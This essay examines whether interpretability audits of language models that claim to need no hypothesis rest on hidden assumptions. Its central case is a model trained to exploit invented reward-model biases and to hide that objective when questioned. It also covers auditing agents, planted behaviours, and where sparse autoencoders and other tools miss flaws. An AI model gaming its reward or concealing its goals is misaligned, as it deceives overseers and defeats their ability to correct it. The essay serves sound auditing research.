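# Hidden assumptions in interpretability audits that claim to need no hypothesis

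## What an open-ended audit of a language model does

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT run on such models. Auditing a model means investigating whether it has flaws that its developer never intended, such as a habit of deceiving users or a goal that it does not disclose. Auditors can question the model and read its answers, and they can also examine the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Interpretability is the field that tries to turn those numbers into something a person can understand. Some interpretability methods are said to need no hypothesis about what is wrong, because they will show whatever is there. How far this is true depends on the assumptions built into the method before anyone reads its output.

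A targeted audit starts with the hypothesis that a model has a particular flaw, such as flattery, and tests for it. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier. The auditor runs the model on texts that show the flaw and texts that don't, and records its activations. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token (a word or part of a word). A statistical method such as logistic regression then finds the weighting of those numbers that best separates the two sets of texts. The resulting probe can score new text for flattery, but it gives no information about any other flaw. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of standard evaluations, which test only for the abilities and tendencies their designers had in mind and so miss, for example, an unexpected shift between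 two versions of a model.

An open-ended audit looks for a model's flaws without naming them in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish tasks where the concept is an input from tasks where it is the output. Someone who wants to detect whether a text mentions dogs already has the concept, while someone who wants to know what makes people click on a headline hopes to find one. They note that an "unknown" concept may still be a familiar one, since a researcher can know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

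In practice, auditors combine the two approaches. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on that model's safety testing, describes an investigation of the model's internals that used both "unsupervised" methods (the usual technical term for open-ended ones) and supervised methods, including probes.

### From activations to a finding

An open-ended audit with interpretability tools has four steps. The auditor breaks activations into parts, describes the parts in words, and compares them with something that counts as normal. A reader then decides which differences are flaws. Real audits do not always follow this order, and some treat the comparison so briefly that it is easy to miss.

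Breaking up is necessary because the single entries of an activation rarely mean anything on their own; each one takes part in representing many unrelated things. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. A direction is itself a list of numbers, as long as the activation. The full set is the SAE's dictionary. One direction in the dictionary is a feature, and researchers take it to stand for one property of the text or of the model's processing. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a commercial model. In slightly simplified notation, their SAE approximates an activation $x$ by

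$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i , \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i).$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary, $d_i$ is the direction belonging to feature $i$, and $b$ is a constant list of numbers that the SAE adds every time. The quantity $f_i(x)$ measures how active feature $i$ is on this activation. To get it, the SAE multiplies $x$ entry by entry with learned weights $w_i$, sums the products and adds a learned offset $c_i$; the function ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero. Training adjusts $b$ and every $d_i$, $w_i$ and $c_i$ so as to make this loss as small as possible:

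$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\, \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i\rVert_2 \right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ means an average over the activations in the training data. The squared distance $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2$ is large when the reconstruction is poor. The sum after it grows with the total activity of the features, which pushes training towards using few of them at once. The sum multiplies each activity by the length of its direction, $\lVert d_i\rVert_2$, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activities and stretching the directions to match. Researchers choose $\lambda$, which sets the weight of the activity penalty relative to the reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues used 5 and said that other values might have worked better.

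They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. An auditor who reads only the features will miss the rest, which is up to 35 per cent of the variance.

The features come out of training without names. To interpret one, a person can look at the texts on which it is most active. For one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, these are nearly all about the Golden Gate Bridge. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of features, so a language model usually does it. In the basic method that Peng and colleagues describe, the model receives some texts on which the feature is strongly active and some on which it is not, and generates a short label for what the first group has in common. To test the label, researchers can have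 a language model mark which new texts contain the labelled concept, then measure how well those marks match the feature's actual activity.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which breaks up activations and describes them in one step. An NLA consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a passage of text, and the other rebuilds the activation from that text alone. The passages are easy to read but can contain false statements. For a text about a royal dynasty, for example, the description might mention a king who does not appear in it.

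A list of labelled features does not by itself show that anything is wrong. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet but warned against reading much into their existence, since knowing about lies is different from telling them. The auditor needs something to compare the list with. In model comparison, also called model diffing, the auditor uses a second model for this and looks only at what differs. Anthropic likens this to the way programmers approve a software update by reading the 50 lines that changed instead of the whole program, which might have a million.

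Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, present model diffing as a way to find "unknown unknowns", tendencies that no existing test covers. They trained a crosscoder, a joint dictionary of features, on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The features found only in Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and those found only in Llama included one for American exceptionalism. Each model served as the baseline for the other. The standard crosscoder also has a built-in bias toward features that both models share, which makes it poorly suited to finding differences, so they had to redesign it to reserve space for features found in only one model.

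The last step is reading the results, and there are more of them than anyone can get through. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread note that even a short transcript can yield thousands to millions of feature activations, and that many features are "boring" ones about syntax or particular word choices. People used to do this reading, but increasingly an auditing agent does it. The agent is a language model that runs the investigation itself, with tools for questioning and inspecting the target model. *AuditBench* (2026) tests such agents on 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours.

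### The model that flattered its graders

One frequently discussed audit in this literature illustrates all four steps. It examined a planted-behaviour model (or "model organism"), which researchers had trained to have a known flaw so that they could test auditors on it.

Developers commonly finish training a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chatbot produces answers, a second model called the reward model scores them to imitate human judgement, and training reinforces whatever scores well. The reward model makes mistakes, and a chatbot could learn to exploit them. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a chatbot that does this. They invented 52 reward model biases. Under these biases, reward models score recipes higher for containing chocolate, whether or not it belongs there, score Python code higher for using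 an unidiomatic naming style, and score answers lower for advising people to see a doctor.

The researchers then generated documents (paper abstracts, company memos, chat logs) that treat these biases as established findings, and continued training Claude 3.5 Haiku on them. Next, they trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and held back 5. The finished model also exploited those 5, and sometimes exploited biases it first encountered in a news article in the prompt. When the researchers repeated the procedure without the documents, exploitation of the 5 barely rose, from 17 to 20 per cent, so the model seems to have exploited them mainly because of what it learned from the documents. The researchers concluded that the model had a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models liked. They also trained it not to reveal this when questioned.

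Four teams that knew nothing about how the model had been trained then audited it. Three of them had its weights (the learned numbers that define it) and samples of its training data. The samples were a large general corpus in which one document in 10,000 came from the invented literature, about 70,000 example conversations, and about 10,000 high-scoring transcripts from the reinforcement learning. Team 4, whose researchers were from outside Anthropic, could only send the model messages and read its replies.

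| Team | Access | Route | Hours worked (total person-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | Found a feature for reward-model bias | 1.5 (1.5) |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Catalogued odd behaviours, then found such a feature | 11 (31) |
| 3 | Weights, data, no SAEs | Prompted the model into leaking hints, then searched the data | 6 (10) |
| 4 | Messages only | Did not find the objective | 14+ (70+) |

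The three successful teams all found the invented documents, which made it easy to get the full list of biases. Team 3 found one by luck when it searched for "Carlos Mendoza", a name that the language model that wrote the documents kept reusing. The team had already planned better search terms and was about to try them. Team 4 identified fewer than 15 per cent of the behaviours.

What the teams knew at the start matters as much as what they had access to, and they knew more than Anthropic's summary for general readers suggests. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the auditor as knowing that *something* is up with the model and nothing else. But the teams had written instructions to carry out an "open-ended investigation into concerning model behaviors". They also read there that they would later receive one specific behaviour and would have to explain it and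 list others with the same root cause, and that the designers believed they knew the correct answers. So the teams knew that a flaw existed, that someone had put it there, and that it probably caused several behaviours. Teams 1 to 3 also knew that the training had used "high-reward" outputs, which in hindsight is a fair hint.

Team 1's success shows how such knowledge gets into the method. The researcher used the wording of the instructions to write the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors", ran the model on it, and inspected the most active SAE features. One of them was active on training documents about reward-model biases. This took 90 minutes, and at first the SAE seemed to have exposed hidden knowledge in the model.

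Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence as a query in an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by closeness of meaning and doesn't use the model under audit. One of the invented documents ranked 20th. The sentence and the documents are both about AI systems misbehaving, which may have been enough for the search to find one. The SAE did better with a transcript in which the model slips chocolate into a recipe. Using the transcript as a search query generally brings up nothing incriminating, but SAE features for reward-model bias are active while the model writes the recipe. Anthropic advises against strong conclusions about which techniques work best, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and skills.

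Outside researchers can now examine a version of the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and used a ready-made SAE that was not trained on the invented documents. Among the 20 most active features at the point where the assistant's reply begins, they found one that is active when the model exploits a bias, whether by quoting a country's population or by urging the user to vote. In the ordinary Llama model, the same feature is active mainly on chemistry and other technical text, including some on machine learning. A labeller using the ordinary model would have had little reason to call it a sign of anything wrong. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear whether the feature would have helped a team that did not know the answer. Auditing agents have since investigated the original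 model too, some of them with NLAs.

### Form, selection and fault

The commitments that enter an audit of this kind fall under three headings.

An assumption about form limits what structure a finding can have. An SAE can return only directions and sums of directions. Templeton and colleagues openly base their approach on the hypothesis that models represent meaningful concepts as directions, and call dictionary learning the natural method if one accepts it. If a flaw has no direction of its own, because it is spread over many features or arises only from how they interact over a long conversation, the dictionary has no entry for it and the auditor has no feature to inspect.

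Auditors make an assumption about selection when they choose how to rank outputs, because they read only those that rank high enough. Team 1 ranked features by their activity on a single token, which happened to be the full stop at the end of the sentence. The researcher went through almost 200 features before reaching the right one, and would have found it much sooner by using the word "behaviors". An auditor who stopped at 50 would have reported nothing. Comparing models raises a similar problem. OpenAI points out that the features whose activity differs most between two models may not be the ones that cause the behaviour under investigation.

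An assumption about fault determines which findings count as flaws. Two of the teams noticed that the model treated 2025 as the current year, and they spent time investigating this. It was odd, and it had the same origin as the hidden objective, since many of the invented documents were set in 2025. Marks and colleagues nonetheless class it as a red herring because it had no bearing on the behaviour they had planted. They could make that judgement because they had designed the game and knew what the teams were supposed to find. Nobody has that knowledge for a model headed for release, so whoever reads the output has to decide whether a wrong date is a harmless oddity or a sign of a problem.

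Targeted audits also make all three kinds of assumption. Someone who builds a probe for flattery assumes that a weighted sum of activation entries can detect flattery, that scores above some threshold are worth examining, and that flattery is bad. The probe differs from Team 1's method in that its builder wrote down "flattery" beforehand, while the researcher on Team 1 wrote down only "potentially concerning behaviors". This may be only a difference of degree, if the vaguer phrase is itself a very broad hypothesis. Marks and colleagues talk as if it is when they suggest that Team 4 failed because, without the training data, it had a very large space of hypotheses to search. On that view, an open-ended audit differs from a targeted one only in considering more possibilities. On the opposing view, the difference is one of kind, because an open-ended audit can find a flaw nobody had thought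 to list, and no test for listed flaws can do that, however long the list.

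## The case that open-ended methods differ in kind

SAEs seem to do badly at targeted tasks without doing badly at open-ended ones, which would be surprising if an open-ended method were just a targeted method with a longer list of hypotheses. Peng and colleagues start from two large 2025 evaluations in which simpler methods outperformed SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues ran 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and found that a classifier that used SAE features did no better than one that used the model's activations directly. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simple baselines detected them better than an SAE did. One of these baselines was asking a language model whether the concept was present. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to these results by giving SAE research a lower priority.

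In all these tests the researcher supplied the concept. Peng and colleagues attribute the poor scores to lost information, since an SAE's reconstruction contains less than the activation it came from. That loss is a disadvantage when the researcher already knows what to look for, but a probe can't produce a list of candidate concepts for a researcher who needs one.

Their main example of discovery is an earlier study of news headlines by the same five researchers. They trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, kept the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model label those features. Each label then became a hypothesis about what readers click on. A hypothesis-driven study might instead start with a hypothesis, such as that negative wording gets more clicks. More of the hypotheses from the SAE were statistically significant than of those from topic modelling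 or from asking a language model directly.

Peng and colleagues also point out that discovery and detection tolerate different errors. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can check the headlines for that concept directly, without the SAE. A feature that is active on only half of the relevant headlines is a bad detector but may still be a good hint. This is probably the best reason in the paper to see a difference in kind, because a discovery tool and a detection tool have to be good at different things. The later check can remove bad candidates, though it can't recover a good one that the dictionary never produced. Peng and colleagues also accept that SAEs may be useful for known concepts, where some recent results are better.

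### A dictionary as a list of hypotheses

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the same idea to the text that models write. They run each text through a reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, and note which SAE features are active anywhere in it. The text can come from any model, since the reader only labels it. Their SAE has 65,536 features, of which 61,521 have labels. To compare two collections, they calculate the share of texts in each on which a feature is active, and look at the features whose shares differ most.

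They describe the dictionary as a "large hypothesis space". That description conflicts with calling such methods hypothesis-free, because a method that tests 61,521 labels has 61,521 hypotheses. A defender can answer that these hypotheses came from training rather than from a person, so the auditor doesn't need to have thought of any of them.

The best-known result concerns xAI's Grok 4. Jiang and colleagues gave it and nine other leading models 1,000 chat prompts, took the 200 features with the largest gaps and relabelled them. A language model condensed these into at most ten hypotheses, guided by a query about the most "significant, interesting" differences, and another checked each hypothesis against every response. Jiang and colleagues concluded that Grok 4 clarifies ambiguities more often than the other nine. One prompt describes eggs going in and out of a carton, then asks how many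 have left the basket. Grok 4 replied that nobody had mentioned a basket and worked through several possible meanings of the question. The size of the difference is unclear. The main results put it at 20 percentage points, but the full list of hypotheses has no entry with that wording. The closest entry, asking for more context to clarify what the user wants, shows a gap of 45.6 points over GPT-5, the next model.

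Not all of this required an SAE. In one of the baselines, a language model read the answers to each prompt side by side and described how they differed, and the researchers then grouped the descriptions. This baseline found Grok 4's habit of ending with an invitation to continue, with a gap of 46.1 points, close to the 46.3 the SAE method had found. The baselines used 25 to 28 million tokens, against 3.5 million for the SAE method, and the differences they found were smaller on average. But this baseline was also open-ended, since its instructions named no trait. If open-ended methods do differ in kind, the difference is in how the researcher asks the question, and the SAE's dictionary is one of several ways to ask an open-ended one.

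The baseline did miss one of the stranger findings, which it is hard to imagine anyone putting on a list of things to test for. Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 examples from the data used to fine-tune Tülu 3, an open model, for features of prompts that tended to occur with particular features of responses. Mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompt went with "hope" in the response, because answers to maths problems often contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote those answers. Tülu 3 had picked it up and also used it in answers to some coding questions, mostly ones with several parts and a character.

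Jiang and colleagues say that an SAE's training data affects which features it learns, and therefore which hypotheses are available. Goodfire, the company that made the dictionary they used, had also removed "a significant portion of harmful features", which may be why some 4,000 features have no label. Anyone using this dictionary to look for harmful behaviour would be missing some of the relevant entries.

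### The model that answered in Russian

The example that advocates of open-ended methods find most persuasive comes from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early training versions of the model sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish or Arabic when the prompt was entirely in English. In one transcript about suicide and self-harm, the model switched to Russian. The prompt mentions vodka, so a natural guess would be that this word triggered the switch.

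Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA over the transcript, and its descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. On their reading, the model took faint, misleading cues as signs that the user was not a native English speaker, and became fixated on the idea that the user's real language was Russian. When they replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

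Next they took five transcripts in which the model switched to five different languages (Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish) and counted how often the NLA descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model wrote a word in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed close to zero, so the mentions were not random. By this point the investigation had become targeted, since the researchers knew what to count.

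Because the mentions appeared early and persisted, the researchers suspected the training data. If someone had translated foreign-language prompts into English but mistakenly left the responses in the original language, a model trained on those pairs would learn to look for traces of the user's original language in English text, because those traces predict the language of the response. The researchers later found such pairs in the training data.

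Fraser-Taliente and colleagues draw two arguments from the case. One is that nobody would have known what to ask. They start an audit with only vague ideas about why a model did something, and these are hard to turn into precise questions. They find it difficult to imagine a question that would have led them to the same observation if they had used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

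The other argument is that a tool's unprompted output is stronger evidence than its answer to a question. An oracle asked whether the model represents the user as Russian may answer yes because the question makes that plausible, regardless of what the activation contains. An NLA gets no question, and so no such hint. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simply rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 per cent. One oracle, asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, fabricated an explanation about memorable brand names.

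### What an unprompted mention is worth

Bayes' rule makes the argument about evidence precise. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that the model represents the user as Russian and $E$ the output of the tool. Then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}.$$

The last fraction is the odds of $H$ before anyone has seen the output. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the output favours $H$.

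These numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an oracle answers yes with probability 0.9 if $H$ is true and 0.3 if it is false, so a yes has a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose also that an NLA description mentions Russian with probability 0.3 if $H$ is true and 0.003 if it is false, so a mention has a likelihood ratio of 100. An auditor who initially gave $H$ a 1 per cent probability should raise it to about 3 per cent after the oracle's yes, or to about 50 per cent after the unprompted mention.

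However, asking the oracle is better for ruling a flaw out. With these numbers, the NLA fails to mention Russian 70 per cent of the time even when $H$ is true, so a description that omits it is only weak evidence against $H$. An auditor who starts out 50 per cent confident in $H$ would go down to 41 per cent after a description that doesn't mention Russian, but to 12.5 per cent after a no from the oracle.

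The advantage also shrinks as an auditor reads more descriptions. Suppose the auditor reads 1,000 and reports that at least one mentions Russian. If the errors are independent, at least one mention has probability $1-0.997^{1000}$, or about 0.95, when $H$ is false, and is practically certain when $H$ is true. The likelihood ratio has dropped from 100 to about 1.05. After 135 descriptions it is already down to 3, the same as for the oracle's yes. If many different oddities would catch the auditor's attention, each one adds another chance of a false alarm.

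The auditor can solve much of this by counting the mentions instead of reporting only that there was one. Among 1,000 descriptions, the auditor should expect about 3 mentions if $H$ is false and 300 if it is true. The errors probably aren't independent, since descriptions of neighbouring tokens concern almost the same text and may repeat the same mistake. Still, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur across tokens are more often true. The persistent mentions in the five transcripts are therefore much better evidence than one striking description would have been.

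The likelihood ratio also falls when the text itself suggests the claim. After the word "vodka", an NLA might mention Russia regardless of what the model infers about the user. If that raised the probability of a false mention from 0.003 to 0.1, the ratio would be 3 again, so it matters that the mentions began before the word appeared.

An NLA is not entirely free of prompting either. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about", then fine-tuned the NLA on its summaries. They say that this prompt deliberately "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. They found a substantial rate of false claims in NLA descriptions, with details wrong more often than themes, but they could measure this only for claims about the text, which anyone can check.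 For claims about what the model represents, such as the user being Russian, the rate is unknown, and the argument depends on it being low.

### Whether anyone needed the tool

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, dispute the claim that nobody would have known what to ask. Three of the four authors also worked on the NLA paper.

Their study is mainly about predicting the effect of changes to a prompt. They collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary conversations and looked for the cause of each by editing the prompt and sampling new responses. Google's Gemma 3 27B, for instance, misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely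 the edit was to change the behaviour. Access to an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle did not improve its predictions over reading the transcript alone.

In an appendix, they discuss the four cases in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used an NLA to explain a behaviour. One is language switching. In another, the model reported the correct result of a sum, 491, although a rigged calculator had returned 492, because it had already worked out the answer while reading the question. In the third, the model was writing a rhyming couplet and had chosen the last word of the second line before starting that line. In the fourth, which the researchers call answer thrashing, the model kept giving a wrong answer that its own working contradicted, because it had memorised the problem with that wrong answer.

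Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour without giving its cause, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 for their five best hypotheses, ten times each. Both models' training data ends before the NLA paper appeared, so neither could have learned the answers from it. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged which hypothesis, if any, was the first to match the published cause.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: in first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: in first three |
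|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language switching | 9/10 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 6/10 |
| Misreported tool result | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Planning in poetry | 2/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Answer thrashing | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |

In the language-switching case, the models had to guess that malformed training data was the cause, and Opus 4.1 ranked it first in nine of ten attempts. An auditor with that guess could have gone straight to the training data without learning that the model represented the user as Russian. So the NLA may well have led the researchers to the answer, but it was not the only way to find it. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can nearly always produce a roughly correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses, and that telling which guess is right is harder.

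The test is small, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, so they may have hinted at the answers, which is difficult to avoid. With ten attempts per case, 6 out of 10 is also a rough figure, and the newer model did oddly worse on language switching, by a wide margin. Even so, the results are evidence against the claim that these causes were unimaginable without the tool.

They do not undermine the argument about evidence, because the fact that a model offers five guesses is no reason to believe any one of them. The main experiment is a stronger objection to it. If unprompted NLA text were strong evidence about why a model behaves as it does, it should have helped Opus 4.8 with its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but in cases where the edit changed the behaviour, they stated that one caused the other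 only 0.6 per cent of the time. An early mention of Russian can thus be good evidence that the model represents the user as Russian, but weak evidence that this is why it answers in Russian. Karvonen and colleagues add that auditors often pick out unusually specific or surprising outputs, which may be more informative than the average output in their experiment.

The best reply to the guessing test is that the test starts from a description of the behaviour. Someone had already noticed that the model was answering in Russian. Until someone notices a behaviour, there is no description from which a model could guess the cause. Karvonen and colleagues grant that generating hypotheses is valuable in such work, for example when auditors scan large numbers of transcripts for unusual tool outputs or look for a hidden behaviour planted in a model. Tülu 3's hopeful phrase supports this reply, because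 the search that found it began without any complaint about the model.

The evidence that NLAs help with noticing is weaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents the model that had been trained to please its reward model. With an NLA and the ability to talk to the model, agents could find the hidden objective without seeing any training data, which agents with earlier tools had not reliably managed. But in a typical successful run, the agent first got the model to put chocolate in a recipe by talking to it, and only then read the NLA descriptions. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. In this case, it helped by connecting the chocolate to reward-model bias, an explanation that agents had trouble reaching without it. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours make this too easy, because narrow training leaves concepts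 in the activations that the prompt does not account for. In naturally occurring cases, the cause is usually something in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place.

The researchers' own method for noticing behaviours used no activations. A language model read the responses to each prompt and rated from 1 to 5 how unexpected they were. When it had only written criteria, it kept flagging dull behaviours that were too similar. The researchers reviewed its choices by hand, revised the instructions many times, and gave it samples from a pool of 185 worked examples. They never told the model which flaw to look for, but they needed the examples to convey what they would find unexpected.

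## The case that every method assumes something and the difference is one of degree

Karvonen and colleagues had to supply examples of the unexpected before a model could find more of it. On a second view of open-ended auditing, every audit requires something similar, because a method can't find anything until someone has decided what form a finding may take. Open-ended and targeted audits would then differ only in how much the auditor assumes and how many possibilities the auditor keeps open.

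### The theory in a sparse autoencoder

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make this argument about SAEs. They oppose what the philosopher Mel Andrews calls the theory-free ideal, the hope that with enough data a researcher could understand a model without human preconceptions. In their view, anyone who uses an SAE has already accepted the theory that features are linear and sparse, even though nobody tells the SAE which concepts to find. The SAE represents activations as a weighted sum of directions, which assumes linearity, and its training penalizes total activity, which assumes that few features are active at once. Training produces a dictionary whether or not the model's activations have this form.

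Some SAE designs add further assumptions. A TopK SAE, a common type, keeps only the $k$ largest feature activities on each token and sets the rest to zero. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this relies on the conjecture that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. Suppose a feature representing that the model is being tested is only weakly active, but still changes the model's answer. A TopK SAE might drop that feature before the auditor sees it.

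The theory also includes the interpreter's own ideas. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say these ideas influence every stage, from how researchers formulate the problem to which trained model they keep and what they take its features to mean. Explanations are for people, so the best one depends on which concepts a person already has, what they find easy to understand, and what they want the explanation for. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can accept a cruder account than someone who has to guarantee its safety.

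Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that researchers may choose a commitment such as sparsity because they think it fits the data or because they expect the results to be easier to understand. Only the first is a reason to believe that the model works that way. An auditor can read ten labels faster than ten thousand whether or not the model's features are sparse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that researchers who think they hold no commitments can very easily hold wrong ones. This is a practical reason not to call a method "hypothesis-free", even if it works well.

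Researchers also influence how finely an SAE divides things up. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) discuss feature splitting, in which different settings produce more or fewer features, with no principled way to choose between the results. One dictionary might have a single feature for flattery, while another has separate features for praising the user's writing and agreeing with the user's politics. Williams and colleagues question whether there is one true set of features, though many researchers regard splitting as an obstacle to finding it. Life scientists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the single correct level, because which one matters most depends on what the scientist is trying to do. If the same is true of language models, an auditor needs a purpose to choose a dictionary, and that purpose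 already narrows what to look for.

### The disentanglement theorem

Part of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument rests on a theorem about a related problem. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) started from the idea that a few independent causes produce the data. For photographs of an object, the causes might be the object's position and the brightness of the light. A representation is a list of numbers computed from a photograph, and it is disentangled if a change in one cause changes only one of the numbers. They proved that, without assumptions about both the method and the data, no method can in general learn a disentangled representation from unlabelled data.

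More exactly, let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ be two or more independent causes whose joint distribution has a density. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that

$$P(f(z)\le u)=P(z\le u)\ \text{ for all } u, \qquad \frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq 0\ \text{ for all } i, j \text{ and almost all } u.$$

The first condition means the scrambled causes $f(z)$ have the same distribution as the original ones. The second means that every scrambled cause depends on every original cause.

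The case of two normally distributed causes shows why. Let $z_1$ be position and $z_2$ brightness, both with mean 0 and variance 1. If someone plots them against each other for many photographs, the points form a round cloud. Now define two new causes by turning the axes through 45 degrees:

$$\hat z_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt 2}.$$

The cloud looks the same as before, and the new causes are again independent and normally distributed, but each of them mixes position with brightness. A process that starts from the new causes, turns them back and then produces the photograph will produce the same photographs just as often as the original process. Someone who has only the photographs can't tell which pair of causes produced them, and a representation that is disentangled for one pair is entangled for the other. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress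 in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even an infinite number of photographs would not help.

The proof extends this to other distributions by stretching each cause separately until it is normally distributed, rotating, and then undoing the stretching. There are infinitely many suitable rotations, so there are infinitely many functions $f$. Researchers had already found similar results for a related technique, nonlinear independent component analysis, and anomaly detection has its own impossibility results.

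Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in how disentangled the results were, and the settings and random starting point seemed to matter more. They found no way to tell a good run from a bad one without labels, so someone who already knew the true causes had to pick out the good runs.

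The theorem doesn't imply that an SAE's features are arbitrary. It places no limit on how the causes produce the data, whereas an SAE allows only weighted sums. It also requires a density, which a cause that is exactly zero most of the time doesn't have. Suppose two features are each rarely active and almost never active together. On a plot, nearly all the points lie on the two axes, and rotating them by 45 degrees moves them off the axes. A point at $(1, 0)$ moves to about $(0.71, 0.71)$, so one active feature becomes two and the total activity rises from 1 to 1.41. Because the SAE penalises total activity, it favours the original features over the rotated ones. Without assuming sparsity, we could not choose between them from the data.

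Locatello and colleagues would agree. They say their theorem doesn't make disentanglement impossible in practice, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit, and they ask researchers to state which structure they assume.

Theorems about SAEs show what this structure might be. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE with a large enough dictionary can recover the true features completely if they are so sparse that almost every activation contains just one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that the data determine the features under certain conditions, including a limit on how many features one data point contains. When such conditions fail, recovering individual features becomes much harder and can be impossible.

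In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) compared data built to fit the assumptions with data that may not fit them. They trained SAEs that differed only in random seed, matched their features, and measured agreement as the number of features active in both SAEs divided by the number active in at least one. On artificial data, made by adding up a few of 4,096 random directions, one of their improved designs reached 99.7 per cent agreement. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the same design reached only 37.5 per cent, slightly less than a standard TopK SAE, and the best of the four designs reached 63.1 per cent. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the training procedure is the main remaining obstacle for the first design, so its low score does not prove that the assumptions are false for Pythia.

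They argue that if two SAEs propose different mechanisms, at most one can be correct. Williams and colleagues could reply that both may be useful for different purposes. Either way, two auditors could apply the same method to the same model and find different features.

### Observing without a question

Philosophers of science were already arguing against theory-free observation in the 1960s, when Carl Hempel attacked what he called the narrow inductivist view of science. On this view, a scientist first collects all the facts, then classifies them, and only then derives general laws. *Recent Problems of Induction*, a set of university teaching notes, reproduces the description that Hempel quoted and rejected, in which a mind of superhuman power records all facts "without selection or a priori guess as to their relative importance". An open-ended audit that assumed nothing would also have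 to record every fact without selection.

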